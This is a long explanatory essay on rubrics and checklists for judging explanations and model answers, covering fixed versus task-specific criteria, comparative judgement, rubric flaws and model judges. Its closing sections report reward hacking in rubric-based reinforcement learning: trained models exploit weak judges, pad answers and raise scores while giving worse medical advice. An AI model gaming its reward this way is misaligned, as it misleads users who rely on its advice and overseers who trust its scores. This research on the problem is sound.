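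Designers who want to find the best explanations can add optional criteria that only strong ones meet, such as ruling out the most tempting wrong option. They can also ask raters which of two passing explanations is better. Either way, they should publish the answer on each criterion along with the verdict, because readers can use eight separate answers to work out a score or apply a different rule, but can't recover those answers from a verdict of "bad".

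## Can one fixed list serve many kinds of task?

Publishing the answer on each criterion is useful only if the criteria suit the explanation. A rater using Rubrik answers the same thirteen questions whether the explanation is about a logical fallacy or a learner's essay. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues say a fundamental assumption of their work is that explanations with very different goals share recognisable features. If that is wrong, a single list will be too vague for some tasks and misleading for others.

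### Do good explanations have anything in common?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "Why did he eat it instead of throwing it away?" or "Why did he eat an apple and not a pear?" "He was hungry" answers the first question but not the second. Context also determines what kind of reason is relevant. Asked why a driver died in a crash, a doctor might cite blood loss and a mechanic might cite faulty brakes. Which explanation is better depends on what the person asking wants to find out.

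Other researchers have looked for virtues that good explanations share. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the computer scientist Tim Miller, who also connect explanations with why-questions. Miller found that the most important criteria people use to judge explanations were probability, simplicity, generality and coherence with prior beliefs. For example, a doctor who traces a fever, a cough and a rash to one infection gives a simpler explanation than one who blames three separate illnesses. A mechanic's explanation is simpler in the same way if it traces three faults to one flat battery, even though the subject is different.

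These findings are about what people prefer, which may not be what makes an explanation good. One of the four criteria also varies between readers because their prior beliefs differ.

The two views can be combined. Context can determine which question someone is asking, and the general virtues can help us compare the answers. But context can't settle everything. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that if van Fraassen puts no limits on what may count as relevant, any fact can explain any other. Someone could declare that the writer's name is relevant to what Jack picks, and the breakfast explanation would become a good one. A reason should bear on the answer in every context, but what bears on it depends on the subject, and a general list can't specify that.

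### One sentence and two readers

Suppose an explanation of why liquids 1 and 4 are the same substance includes the sentence "Density doesn't depend on the amount of liquid." A chemist can skip that sentence, but a seventh-grader may need it, because without it they have no obvious reason to trust the matching densities over the different masses.

Under Rubrik's conciseness question, a sentence is excess if it is "not required to understand the answer". The same sentence can be excess for a chemist, which makes the explanation a bad commentary, but necessary for a seventh-grader, for whom the explanation can pass. Both verdicts are correct, so training raters better wouldn't and shouldn't remove the difference.

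Rubrik therefore requires raters to settle the context before they start. Once everyone knows the reader is a chemist, the sentence gets one verdict. This deals with the apparent contradiction, but it also moves part of the standard out of the list and into the description of the context.

Some criteria depend on the reader more than others. Whether an explanation names the chosen answer hardly depends on the reader. But the word choice question is whether the language is "tailored to the given context", and the appropriateness question is whether the explanation matches the expectations of that context. The conciseness question doesn't mention the context, but nobody can answer it without knowing what the reader knows. These are three of the six commentary dimensions, and failing any one of them is enough for a bad verdict. In the trial, almost all of the models' bad commentaries failed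 on conciseness, which depends heavily on the reader.

Several of Rubrik's questions set a general standard, and the context is supposed to make it specific. They resemble the rule "Drive at a safe speed", which suits every road because it leaves the speed to the driver. A limit of 50 kilometres per hour suits fewer roads, but two police officers can apply it consistently.

The trial's description of the context was too short to do this. It identified the audience as researchers in a formal academic setting without specifying whether they already knew what an appeal to emotion is, so two raters could accept it and still imagine different readers. A fuller description might specify that the reader knows the names of the seven fallacies but not their definitions. That would help, but writing one for every task is already much of the work of writing task-specific criteria.

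The trial also used the same audience for all four tasks, so it can't show whether the list works for different readers. It didn't test other languages either, and Galvan-Sosa and colleagues took their criteria from studies of English. They expect the list to extend to other languages, but acknowledge that communities may differ over what an explanation is.

### A quality that the list can't predict

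*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument against fixed lists. In the CARMO method, a language model writes new criteria for each question before it scores the answers.

In their argument, each criterion *c* assigns a number to every pair of a question and an answer, and so does the true quality, *R*. A rubric that adds up points predicts the quality with a weighted sum:

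predicted *R* = α₁*c*₁ + α₂*c*₂ + … + αₙ*c*ₙ + β

Gupta and colleagues prove that for any finite set of criteria, there is some true quality that varies between answers but has zero correlation with every weighted sum of scores on those criteria. Predicting that quality from such a sum is no more accurate than guessing the average for every answer.

The proof is geometric. We can picture each criterion as an arrow after subtracting its average, so that only its variation remains. Two arrows at right angles represent two quantities with zero correlation. Every weighted sum of two criteria lies in the same plane, and a third arrow can be at right angles to that plane. In general, *n* criteria span at most *n* dimensions. If there are enough different answers to grade, the space of possible qualities has more dimensions than that, so there is always another arrow at right angles to all the criteria.

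For a small example, suppose the list has two criteria, grammar and conciseness, but readers only care whether the evidence supports the answer. Among 400 explanations, support is independent of both criteria:

| Grammatical | Concise | Points | Explanations | Evidence supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| No | No | 0 | 100 | 50 |

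An explanation with two points is no more likely to be good than one with none. We can check this with the formula by counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The covariance of grammar and support is the share of explanations that have both, minus the product of their separate shares, which is ¼ − ½ × ½ = 0. The covariance of conciseness and support is also zero. The covariance of a weighted sum of grammar and conciseness with support is the weighted sum of these two covariances, so it is zero whatever the weights.

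Predicting 0.5 for every explanation gives an average squared error of 0.25. Using the checklist's share of yes answers as the prediction gives 0.375, which is worse than the constant guess.

Adding a question about support would fix this example. But the theorem also applies to the longer list, because readers might care about something independent of all three criteria, such as whether the explanation suits a beginner.

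### Limits of the theorem

The theorem proves only that such a quality exists, not that it is common or that anyone cares about it. The "true quality" could be whether an explanation has an even number of letters. The qualities people care about are usually related to sensible criteria. For instance, someone who has found good evidence is probably more likely to write a coherent explanation.

Gupta and colleagues say they want to show how fixed criteria can fail, not to show that such criteria perform badly in complex real settings. Chen and colleagues go further in their survey, writing that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with true quality approaches zero. The theorem can't support this claim, because it doesn't assign probabilities to the different qualities that might matter.

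It also covers only weighted sums. Suppose the two criteria are "the reader is a beginner" and "the explanation spells out every step", and an explanation is good if the answers match. If all four combinations are equally common, neither criterion correlates with quality, and no weighted sum can predict it. But a rule that compares the two answers predicts it perfectly. A fixed list can therefore handle some differences in context if its rule does more than add points. Rubrik's rule isn't a weighted sum. But no rule based on the two answers could pick out the good explanations in the grammar example, because half the explanations in every row are good.

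The theorem also applies to many methods that adapt their criteria to the task. A program that writes ten criteria for each question and scores the answer on them is still a fixed way of assigning ten numbers to each question and answer, so some quality will have zero correlation with all ten. Gupta and colleagues conclude that criteria need to adapt to the task, but they offer only an informal conjecture that adaptive criteria avoid this problem. The conjecture depends on the program finding criteria that track the new quality, and experiments are needed to test whether programs or people can do that.

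### Criteria for a single question

For the question about Luke and the sheep's brains, a task-specific list might have two items:

- Does the explanation say that the father is trying to make Luke feel guilty or sorry?
- Does it say that this is no substitute for a logical reason to eat?

The guilt explanation passes both items and the irrelevance explanation fails the first, so this list reverses Rubrik's ranking. The list also makes the rater's job easier, because whoever wrote it has already worked out what a good explanation must contain.

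In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote rubrics for 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and the cultures of their speakers. Each criterion had to contain the facts needed to judge it, such as "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "mentions the capital of Canada". Model judges still struggled most with criteria that required a native speaker's judgement, which is harder to write down than a fact.

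HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, is a much larger example. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians helped build it, and it has 48,562 criteria. Each criterion adds points for something the answer should do, such as telling the user to seek urgent care, or subtracts points for something harmful. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible.

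HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. Nagl reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on these criteria about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes a similar check of a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 judgements. Gemma's macro F1 against the physicians' labels was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians against their colleagues.

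The model did slightly better than the physicians, but neither figure is high. Chance would give about 0.5, so the physicians got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Both checks used the shared criteria, so they don't show how well judges apply the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

A specific criterion also does little good if it barely affects the judge's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the answers unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures.

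### Do specific criteria work better?

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared general and specific criteria on HealthBench questions. Model judges tried to pick the better of two answers using no criteria, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared by many questions, or criteria written for that question. They did best with the question's own criteria. With the more general lists, both answers often met every criterion and tied.

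The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The good answers came from physicians, but Dhole produced the bad ones by telling a model to satisfy criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer can be clear and complete but discuss the wrong problem, which the question's own criteria will detect. The differences between real explanations are usually subtler.

Nagl's survey of legal grading covers more realistic answers, and concludes that a rubric written for the task improves agreement between model judges and human graders more than anything else does. In one study of four American law finals, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78–0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66–0.80 when it didn't. Part of this improvement is unsurprising, since the professor wrote both the rubric and the grades. In a study of German exams, a grading scheme raised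 GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than a sample solution did, and having both raised it most. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

Some general criteria also worked well, as long as the judge had other information about the task. In BenGER, a test using German legal cases, a judge applied ten general criteria and could compare each answer with a reference solution. Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human graders. By contrast, open models that graded German criminal-law answers without a rubric or a sample solution had correlations near zero with human graders. The judge therefore needs to know what a good answer to the question contains, and a reference solution can supply some of that knowledge.

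The BenGER judge's assessments differed most from people's on presentation and on answers that reached their result by a different route from the reference solution. Lists of expected reasons also handle such answers poorly.

### What specific criteria cost

The most obvious drawback of writing criteria for each task is the expert time it takes. Chen and colleagues report that people spent over 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per task, writing the criteria for ResearchRubrics, the set of 101 research tasks that Sharma and colleagues used to compare yes/no and graded criteria. Another benchmark, of long expert documents, took over ten hours per task. Explanations of multiple-choice answers should each need far less time, but there may be thousands of them.

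Scores on different lists are also hard to compare. If a model meets 70% of the criteria for one question and 80% for another, it may have explained the second answer better, or the second list may have been easier. Researchers can still compare two models on the same set of questions, but they can't easily tell whether a model explains fallacies better than it explains reading passages.

In Abdoli and colleagues' study, models scored substantially higher on the Egyptian questions than on the Iraqi ones. But different native speakers had graded the two sets, and some were more lenient than others, so the researchers couldn't attribute the gap to the models' knowledge alone. The experts also added criteria for the errors in each answer, so they graded two models' answers to the same question against partly different lists.

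A general list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The question "Is it concise?" is worded the same for every task, but raters may tolerate more repetition in an explanation of an essay grade than in one about Jack's breakfast.

### Lists written by language models

Since expert time is expensive, researchers often ask a language model to write the criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and other subjects. They chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Model judges then tried to pick the better answer with no list, with a list they wrote themselves, or with the experts' list.

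| Judge | No list | Its own list | Experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For all seven judges in this comparison, the experts' lists outperformed the models' own by 22–28 percentage points. Five methods of generating lists recovered only 26–54% of the experts' criteria. Most of the generated criteria matched none of the experts', though some may have been reasonable points that the experts considered not essential. Generating more criteria or revising them repeatedly made little difference.

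The request "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" shows what the models missed, because nobody can answer it without an interest rate. The experts' list rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model's list checked the calculation, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% and failed the one that asked. The same could easily happen with explanations. If a multiple-choice question is ambiguous, a good explanation should say so, but a list written as if the answer were obvious would give no credit for this.

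A poor list can make a judge less accurate than having no list. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-ended Tasks* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a list, but 42.9% with criteria it had written from the question alone.

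This seems to conflict with RubricBench, where the models' own lists helped, but the difference may come from how the pairs were selected. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that mislead a judge who relies on appearances, so even a mediocre list could be better than none. In JudgeBench, the better answer is often the one that solves the problem correctly, and a list written without solving the problem may distract the judge from checking the solution.

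Shen and colleagues improved the lists by showing GPT-4o eight sample answers before it wrote the criteria, which raised its accuracy to 66.8%. They then had it split any criterion that more than two of the eight answers satisfied, remove duplicates and reduce the weight of overlapping criteria, which brought accuracy to 73.3%. Another step removed any criterion that favoured answers by a weaker model over answers by GPT-4o. This is a convenient way to catch bad criteria, but it would also remove a good criterion on which the weaker model happened to do better. The other judge, Llama 3.1, was 57.4% accurate with no list. Its accuracy fell to 41.5% with criteria written from the question alone, but was 56.0% with criteria written after seeing sample answers and 64.8% with the full method.

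Chen and colleagues also report that criteria written by one model tend to be consistent with each other but differ considerably from those written by another. A score could then depend on which model wrote the list as well as on which one applied it.

### A short core with specific items

A mixed list could avoid some of these drawbacks. Its core items might require every explanation to name the chosen answer, give a reason relevant to that answer, and avoid contradicting itself. One or two more items would specify what a good explanation must mention for the particular question.

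A few specific items may provide much of the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash only two randomly chosen criteria from each expert list, it picked the better answer 75.4% of the time. It did so 58.0% of the time with its own full list and 85.3% with eight expert criteria. The comparisons covered many kinds of request, so the figures might differ for explanations.

Designers don't always need a new item for every question. CUBE's fallacy task has 1,000 questions but only seven types of fallacy, so seven items could cover all the questions. For an appeal to emotion, the item might be "Does the explanation identify the emotion and say that it takes the place of a reason?" Even at three hours per item, writing all seven would take 21 hours. Essay grading could use one description for each of its three grades. The commonsense task is harder to cover with a fixed list because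 each ending is likely or unlikely for its own reasons, and a rater can't get those reasons from knowing that the right answer is C.

Another option is to keep the general questions and explain what they mean for each task, as McNeill and Krajcik did when they adapted their science rubric to the liquids task. "Does it give evidence?" could come with a note that the evidence in Luke's case is the attempt to make him feel guilty. Chen and colleagues report that in one test of research reports, turning general criteria into concrete checks for each task worked significantly better than using the general definitions.

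The results for the core and the specific items should stay separate. Researchers could use the core for rough comparisons between tasks and the specific items to judge explanations of the same question. The list also needs a way to handle a sound reason that its author didn't foresee. Nagl proposes sending legal answers with such reasons to the examiner. A rater could similarly flag an explanation for a second person instead of failing it.

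## When do checklist scores part from quality as experts see it?

A rater can only flag an unforeseen reason if they recognise quality that the list doesn't cover. Royce Sadler, the critic of rubrics mentioned earlier, thinks experts do this constantly. In a 2009 paper on preset criteria, he argued that experienced markers judge work as a whole, and often don't know which features matter until they have read it. A marker who notices an important feature that isn't on the list can either ignore it and give a mark they don't believe in, or count it and break the promise to use only the published criteria. Adding the feature to the list doesn't help much, because the next piece may be good or bad for another reason, and a list of everything that could matter would be too long to use.

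An explanation of the fallacy in the story of Luke and the sheep's brains might point out that the starving children will be no better off if Luke clears his plate. None of the criteria discussed so far covers that point, but many readers would think it the best part of the explanation.

A defender of checklists could add a broad question, such as "Does the explanation show what is wrong with the father's argument?" An explanation would then get credit for the point about the children. But the question would leave more to the rater's judgement, so raters would probably agree less often.

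If Sadler is right, experts' overall judgements should track quality better than their checklist scores do. Researchers have tested this in medicine and law.

### Doctors who skip steps

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between timed stations and perform a task at each one, such as examining a patient. *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* describes the two usual ways to score candidates. A yes/no checklist covers small elements of the performance, while a global rating scale covers broader areas of skill.

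In a 1999 study by Brian Hodges and colleagues, experienced doctors scored below less experienced ones on yes/no checklists, but not on examiners' overall ratings. A likely reason is that experienced doctors skip questions they don't need. A student asks every question on the standard list, while an experienced doctor may recognise the illness after three and lose marks for not asking the other twelve.

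Later studies give a more mixed picture. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on ultrasound examinations of the heart. Both the checklist and the overall rating distinguished the skill levels, and the checklist was more reliable. The researchers suggest that it may have done better than the yes/no checklists in earlier studies because its items were scored on five-point scales. If so, part of the problem is the yes/no scoring rather than the use of a list.

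In *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, a small 2026 study, surgeons practised on an artificial model. Experts averaged 10.0 on the checklist and novices 9.4, a gap of about half a standard deviation. On the overall scale, experts averaged 23.5 and novices 18.9, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that overall ratings separate experts from novices better than the checklist does.

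*A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* concludes that no single way of scoring these exams is best, but that growing evidence favours rating broad areas of competence. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* adds that checklists often don't show why someone performed badly, while overall ratings are open to bias.

These checklists mostly record whether a doctor did something, whereas most of Rubrik's questions are about how good the writing is. The closest parallel is an explanation that skips an obvious step. A mathematician may find a two-line proof better than a ten-line one, but the shorter proof would fail a checklist that requires every step.

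### Thirty legal tasks

Raters can also compare pieces instead of scoring them. In comparative judgement, they choose the better piece in each of many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the two methods on the same work. They used 30 tasks from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting questions for a client interview or revising a clause in a contract. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with points for what an answer should contain and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

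The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the answers, instructing it to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. They generated 50 versions of each answer at each level so that the result wouldn't depend on a few unusually good or bad texts.

The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer at each of three levels and either scored them all with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. Yang and colleagues then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

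| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Share of single judgements that match the intended order | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

In the same data, comparisons look almost perfect and rubrics almost useless when measured by rank correlation, but comparisons are only about 13 percentage points better on single judgements.

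The correlation is so much higher because the lawyers' judgements are pooled before the order is checked. About 17 lawyers compared the answers to each task. If each lawyer picks the better answer 66.9% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 17 would pick it about 93% of the time. If each picks it only 54.2% of the time, the majority would pick it about 64% of the time. Pooling increases the gap from 13 points to almost 30.

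The real results were similar. Pooled comparisons put any two levels in the intended order on 83–97% of tasks, while pooled rubric scores did so on 53–60%.

The correlation also has a different scale from accuracy on single judgements. Guessing gives an average correlation of 0 but an accuracy of 50%. With only three levels, one mistake has a large effect. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, and reversing the whole order lowers it to −1.

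Which figure matters depends on the use. Pooling can help someone who is ranking models with many raters, but someone who asks one lawyer to compare two answers should expect the "wrong" choice about a third of the time.

Adding raters won't necessarily fix a rubric, because with more raters the average score settles on whatever the rubric rewards, which may not be what makes an answer better. When Yang and colleagues compared answers at different levels on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Most of the criteria were insensitive to the difference between "excellent" and "intermediate" answers. The better answer got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

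### Did the lawyers reward quality or length?

The intended order comes from instructions to a model, so it may not match real quality. GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" answers to "good" ones in only 69 of 100 comparisons. The researchers chose fairly subtle differences so that the comparisons would not be too easy.

A more serious problem is that the better answers were almost always longer. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time.

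To test the effect of length, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. They kept each "excellent" answer and had the model write a longer version of the weaker one. The lawyers then preferred the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

If length helps an answer as much as shortness hurts it, we can separate its effect from everything else. Let *Q* be the advantage from other differences and *L* the advantage from length:

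0.703 = 0.5 + *Q* + *L*

0.437 = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*

Solving these gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. About two-thirds of the original advantage is associated with length, and with length balanced the lawyers would choose the "excellent" answer about 57% of the time. That is only a little above the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the comparison is rough because nobody scored the new answers with the rubric.

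Some of this may not be bias. A longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and the longer rewrites may have been better in ways unrelated to padding. But after this experiment, there is much less evidence that comparisons detect subtle aspects of quality than the figure of 0.908 suggests.

The results by seniority also fit poorly with Sadler's view. If comparisons work because experts recognise qualities they can't list, the most experienced lawyers should benefit most. But lawyers with up to seven years of experience matched the intended order in about 74% of comparisons, and those with at least 20 years in 56%. The groups were small. Senior lawyers may also have been right to be less impressed by the longer answers, but then the intended order is a poor measure of quality, and we can't use it to show that comparisons are better.

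The study is still a warning about rubrics. Experts wrote the rubrics for the specific tasks and practising lawyers applied them, yet the scores barely reflected a difference that the lawyers saw when they compared answers directly. Eight model judges also did better with comparisons. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the intended order 89% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics.

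It is less clear how far the warning applies to explanations. A two-sentence explanation of why Jack picks the cheese has less room than a legal memo for strengths that are hard to list. Nobody appears to have run the same test on explanations of answers.

### What a ranking can't tell you

A rater can choose between the breakfast explanation and the one that says A is the most natural answer, even though neither is any good. If a rater ranked a thousand explanations this poor, the top one would still be poor.

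Designers can partly fix this by adding a few explanations they consider just good enough and accepting only those that rank higher. But someone then has to decide what is good enough, and anyone who challenges that decision will ask for reasons.

Nagl defends rubrics while accepting that comparisons did better in JudgmentBench. German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for a grade and requires the examiner to reconsider it if they raise a well-founded objection. A student told only that their essay ranked fourteenth out of twenty has nothing specific to object to, but if the examiner answered no to "Does it apply the right statute?", the student can point to the paragraph that does. Nagl therefore recommends rubrics as the default where a grade must be open to audit, although no model judge that uses them is yet robust to manipulation.

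Comparisons may also be less precise than JudgmentBench suggests. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) consider human preferences between two answers to be often coarser and noisier than rubric scores. They tested their own automatically written rubrics against both.

Raters could first compare explanations without the checklist, then use it to record why one was better. If they often prefer explanations that score lower, the checklist needs work. This audit is only useful if someone can say what is wrong with the criteria.

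### Nine ways for a rubric to fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFT, a vocabulary for problems with rubrics. Three experts criticised 85 rubrics over four rounds, and the researchers grouped the problems until no new kinds appeared. The current version lists nine kinds. The examples below are invented, and all concern explanations of why Jack picks the cheese.

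| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A vague term has no definition or example | "Is the explanation satisfying?" |
| Ungrounded checking | Raters must check facts without a source or answer key | "Is everything it says about cheese true?" |
| Bundled criteria | One item covers several requirements | "Is it relevant, accurate and polite?" |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | Nothing about whether it names an option |
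| Rigid criteria | An item demands more than the task did | "Does it quote the passage word for word?" |
| Redundant criteria | Several items reward the same thing | "Is it clear?" and "Is it easy to understand?" |
| Gameable criteria | An item rewards something easy to inflate | "Does it mention five details?" |
| Misaligned criteria | An item measures the wrong thing | "Does it describe how mozzarella is made?" |
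| Badly weighted criteria | Minor items outweigh the main one | Five points for spelling, one for evidence |

Vague terms and bundled items mainly make raters disagree, whereas most of the others can leave them in perfect agreement about the wrong thing.

By these definitions, Rubrik's questions on word choice and conciseness are bundled. Rubrik also has no question about factual accuracy, so accuracy is a missing criterion if users want it. Cohesion and coherence are not redundant, because RIFT allows separate items for a requirement and something that depends on it.

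Aich and colleagues also checked whether real rubrics gave the most weight to the criteria a panel considered most essential. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the more essential criteria tended to have lower weights. On average, an answer could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion and still keep 95% of its score. The panel consisted of five expert roles played by a language model, so some of these disagreements may be the panel's mistakes.

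### Checking the checkers

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied an earlier version of RIFT to three medical benchmarks. One of them, HealthBench Professional, has 1,135 criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of these as misaligned or rigid, 40.7% as subjective and 29.6% as bundled.

Those figures depend heavily on the judge. Five judges flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of criteria as bundled, and between 1.6% and 41.9% of rubrics as gameable. They agreed little about each kind of flaw, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30. The same models agreed much more about whether medical answers met criteria, with kappas of 0.74–0.88.

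When Aich and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the flaw in a rubric, it classified only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. If a model reports a flaw in a rubric, the rubric is therefore worth checking, but it may still be sound.

Dixit and Hosseini's stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they split each bundled criterion into separate items, divided its points equally among them and had the same judge mark the same answers again. Suppose a criterion is worth six points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one gets six points before the split and two afterwards. If the criterion instead requires all three signs, an answer that mentions two gets nothing before the split and four afterwards.

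The scores moved as this predicts. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8.2–15.9 points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. A change in the judge's leniency would have moved both in the same direction. When the researchers split every bundle and scored six models with the same judges, average scores fell by 0.6–2.9 points and the models' ranking stayed the same.

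The experiment shows that a score of 60% has little meaning unless the reader knows how the rubric groups its requirements. The original scores may still be right. If one warning sign is enough to send a patient to hospital, a doctor may have good reason to give full marks for naming only one.

### When the list becomes the target

The writers discussed so far have not tried to satisfy the criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from checking the final result in mathematics, but for medical advice or explanations, researchers increasingly use a rubric.

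A model typically writes several answers to the same question, and a model judge grades each one against the criteria. An answer's reward is usually the share of available points it earns, as in a HealthBench score. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely, and the process repeats for thousands of questions.

Gaps in a checklist matter more when its scores are used to train a model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the only criterion is about the capital, the answer gets full marks. Such cases may be rare in ordinary grading, but in training nothing discourages the error, and the model may learn to repeat whatever else accompanied a high score.

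Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways this can go wrong. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models check the judge's marks.

The model trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Early in the medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. One common error was passing a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. With a stronger judge, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15% and 21%.

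But a better judge can't fix a flawed rubric. When the three strong models compared medical answers, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The balance of the criteria may explain this. People can easily list ten things an answer should mention, but they struggle to list every way it could mislead someone. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% depended on whether its contents were true or whether it avoided a fault, so a model that adds material will tend to gain points. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the balance of the criteria.

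### Higher scores and worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a stronger result from a similar experiment. After training, a small model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, and that weren't used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

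The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see what the reward would encourage. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. A model could therefore increase its reward by leaving out the most important recommendation and mentioning one more test or drug.

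Cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria about the same, so length alone didn't explain the damage. The researchers recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria and giving points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Their full method, which also cancels a group's points for serious faults, raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

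This is a point in favour of all-or-nothing rules, at least within small groups, although they magnify a rater's mistakes.

A model judge applied the physicians' criteria, so these results are not doctors' own judgments. The damage also didn't appear in every field. When two model judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine and the trained model's in writing and dialogue, but they disagreed about science. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found a related pattern within rubrics, where scores for some qualities fell as the total score rose.

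### Can hiding the list prevent this?

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues hid Rubrik from the writers, so they couldn't tailor their explanations to its questions. Hiding the checklist wouldn't prevent the problem in the training experiments, because a model can learn what earns a high score without seeing it.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the model saw only the question during training. To find out how much of the rubric it had absorbed, they had it answer with the criteria in a separate test and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without them. With the stronger judge, the model's behavior with and without the criteria became more alike throughout training, so it had learned much of the rubric's content from the scores.

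A checklist therefore stays independent only if neither its text nor its results are used in training. Even choosing the highest-scoring of 20 explanations optimizes slightly for the checklist, since the chosen explanation may be the one that benefits most from a gap in it.

Rubrik's questions on conciseness and relevance would discourage the long answers that the medical rubrics encouraged, but Rubrik might fail in a different way. If a model got a reward of 1 for any "good" verdict and 0 otherwise, it might learn to write "The right answer is A because it is the most natural continuation" for every question, since offering evidence can only add a way to fail. Rewarding only good justifications would prevent this, but the model could still learn to include false evidence that sounds plausible.

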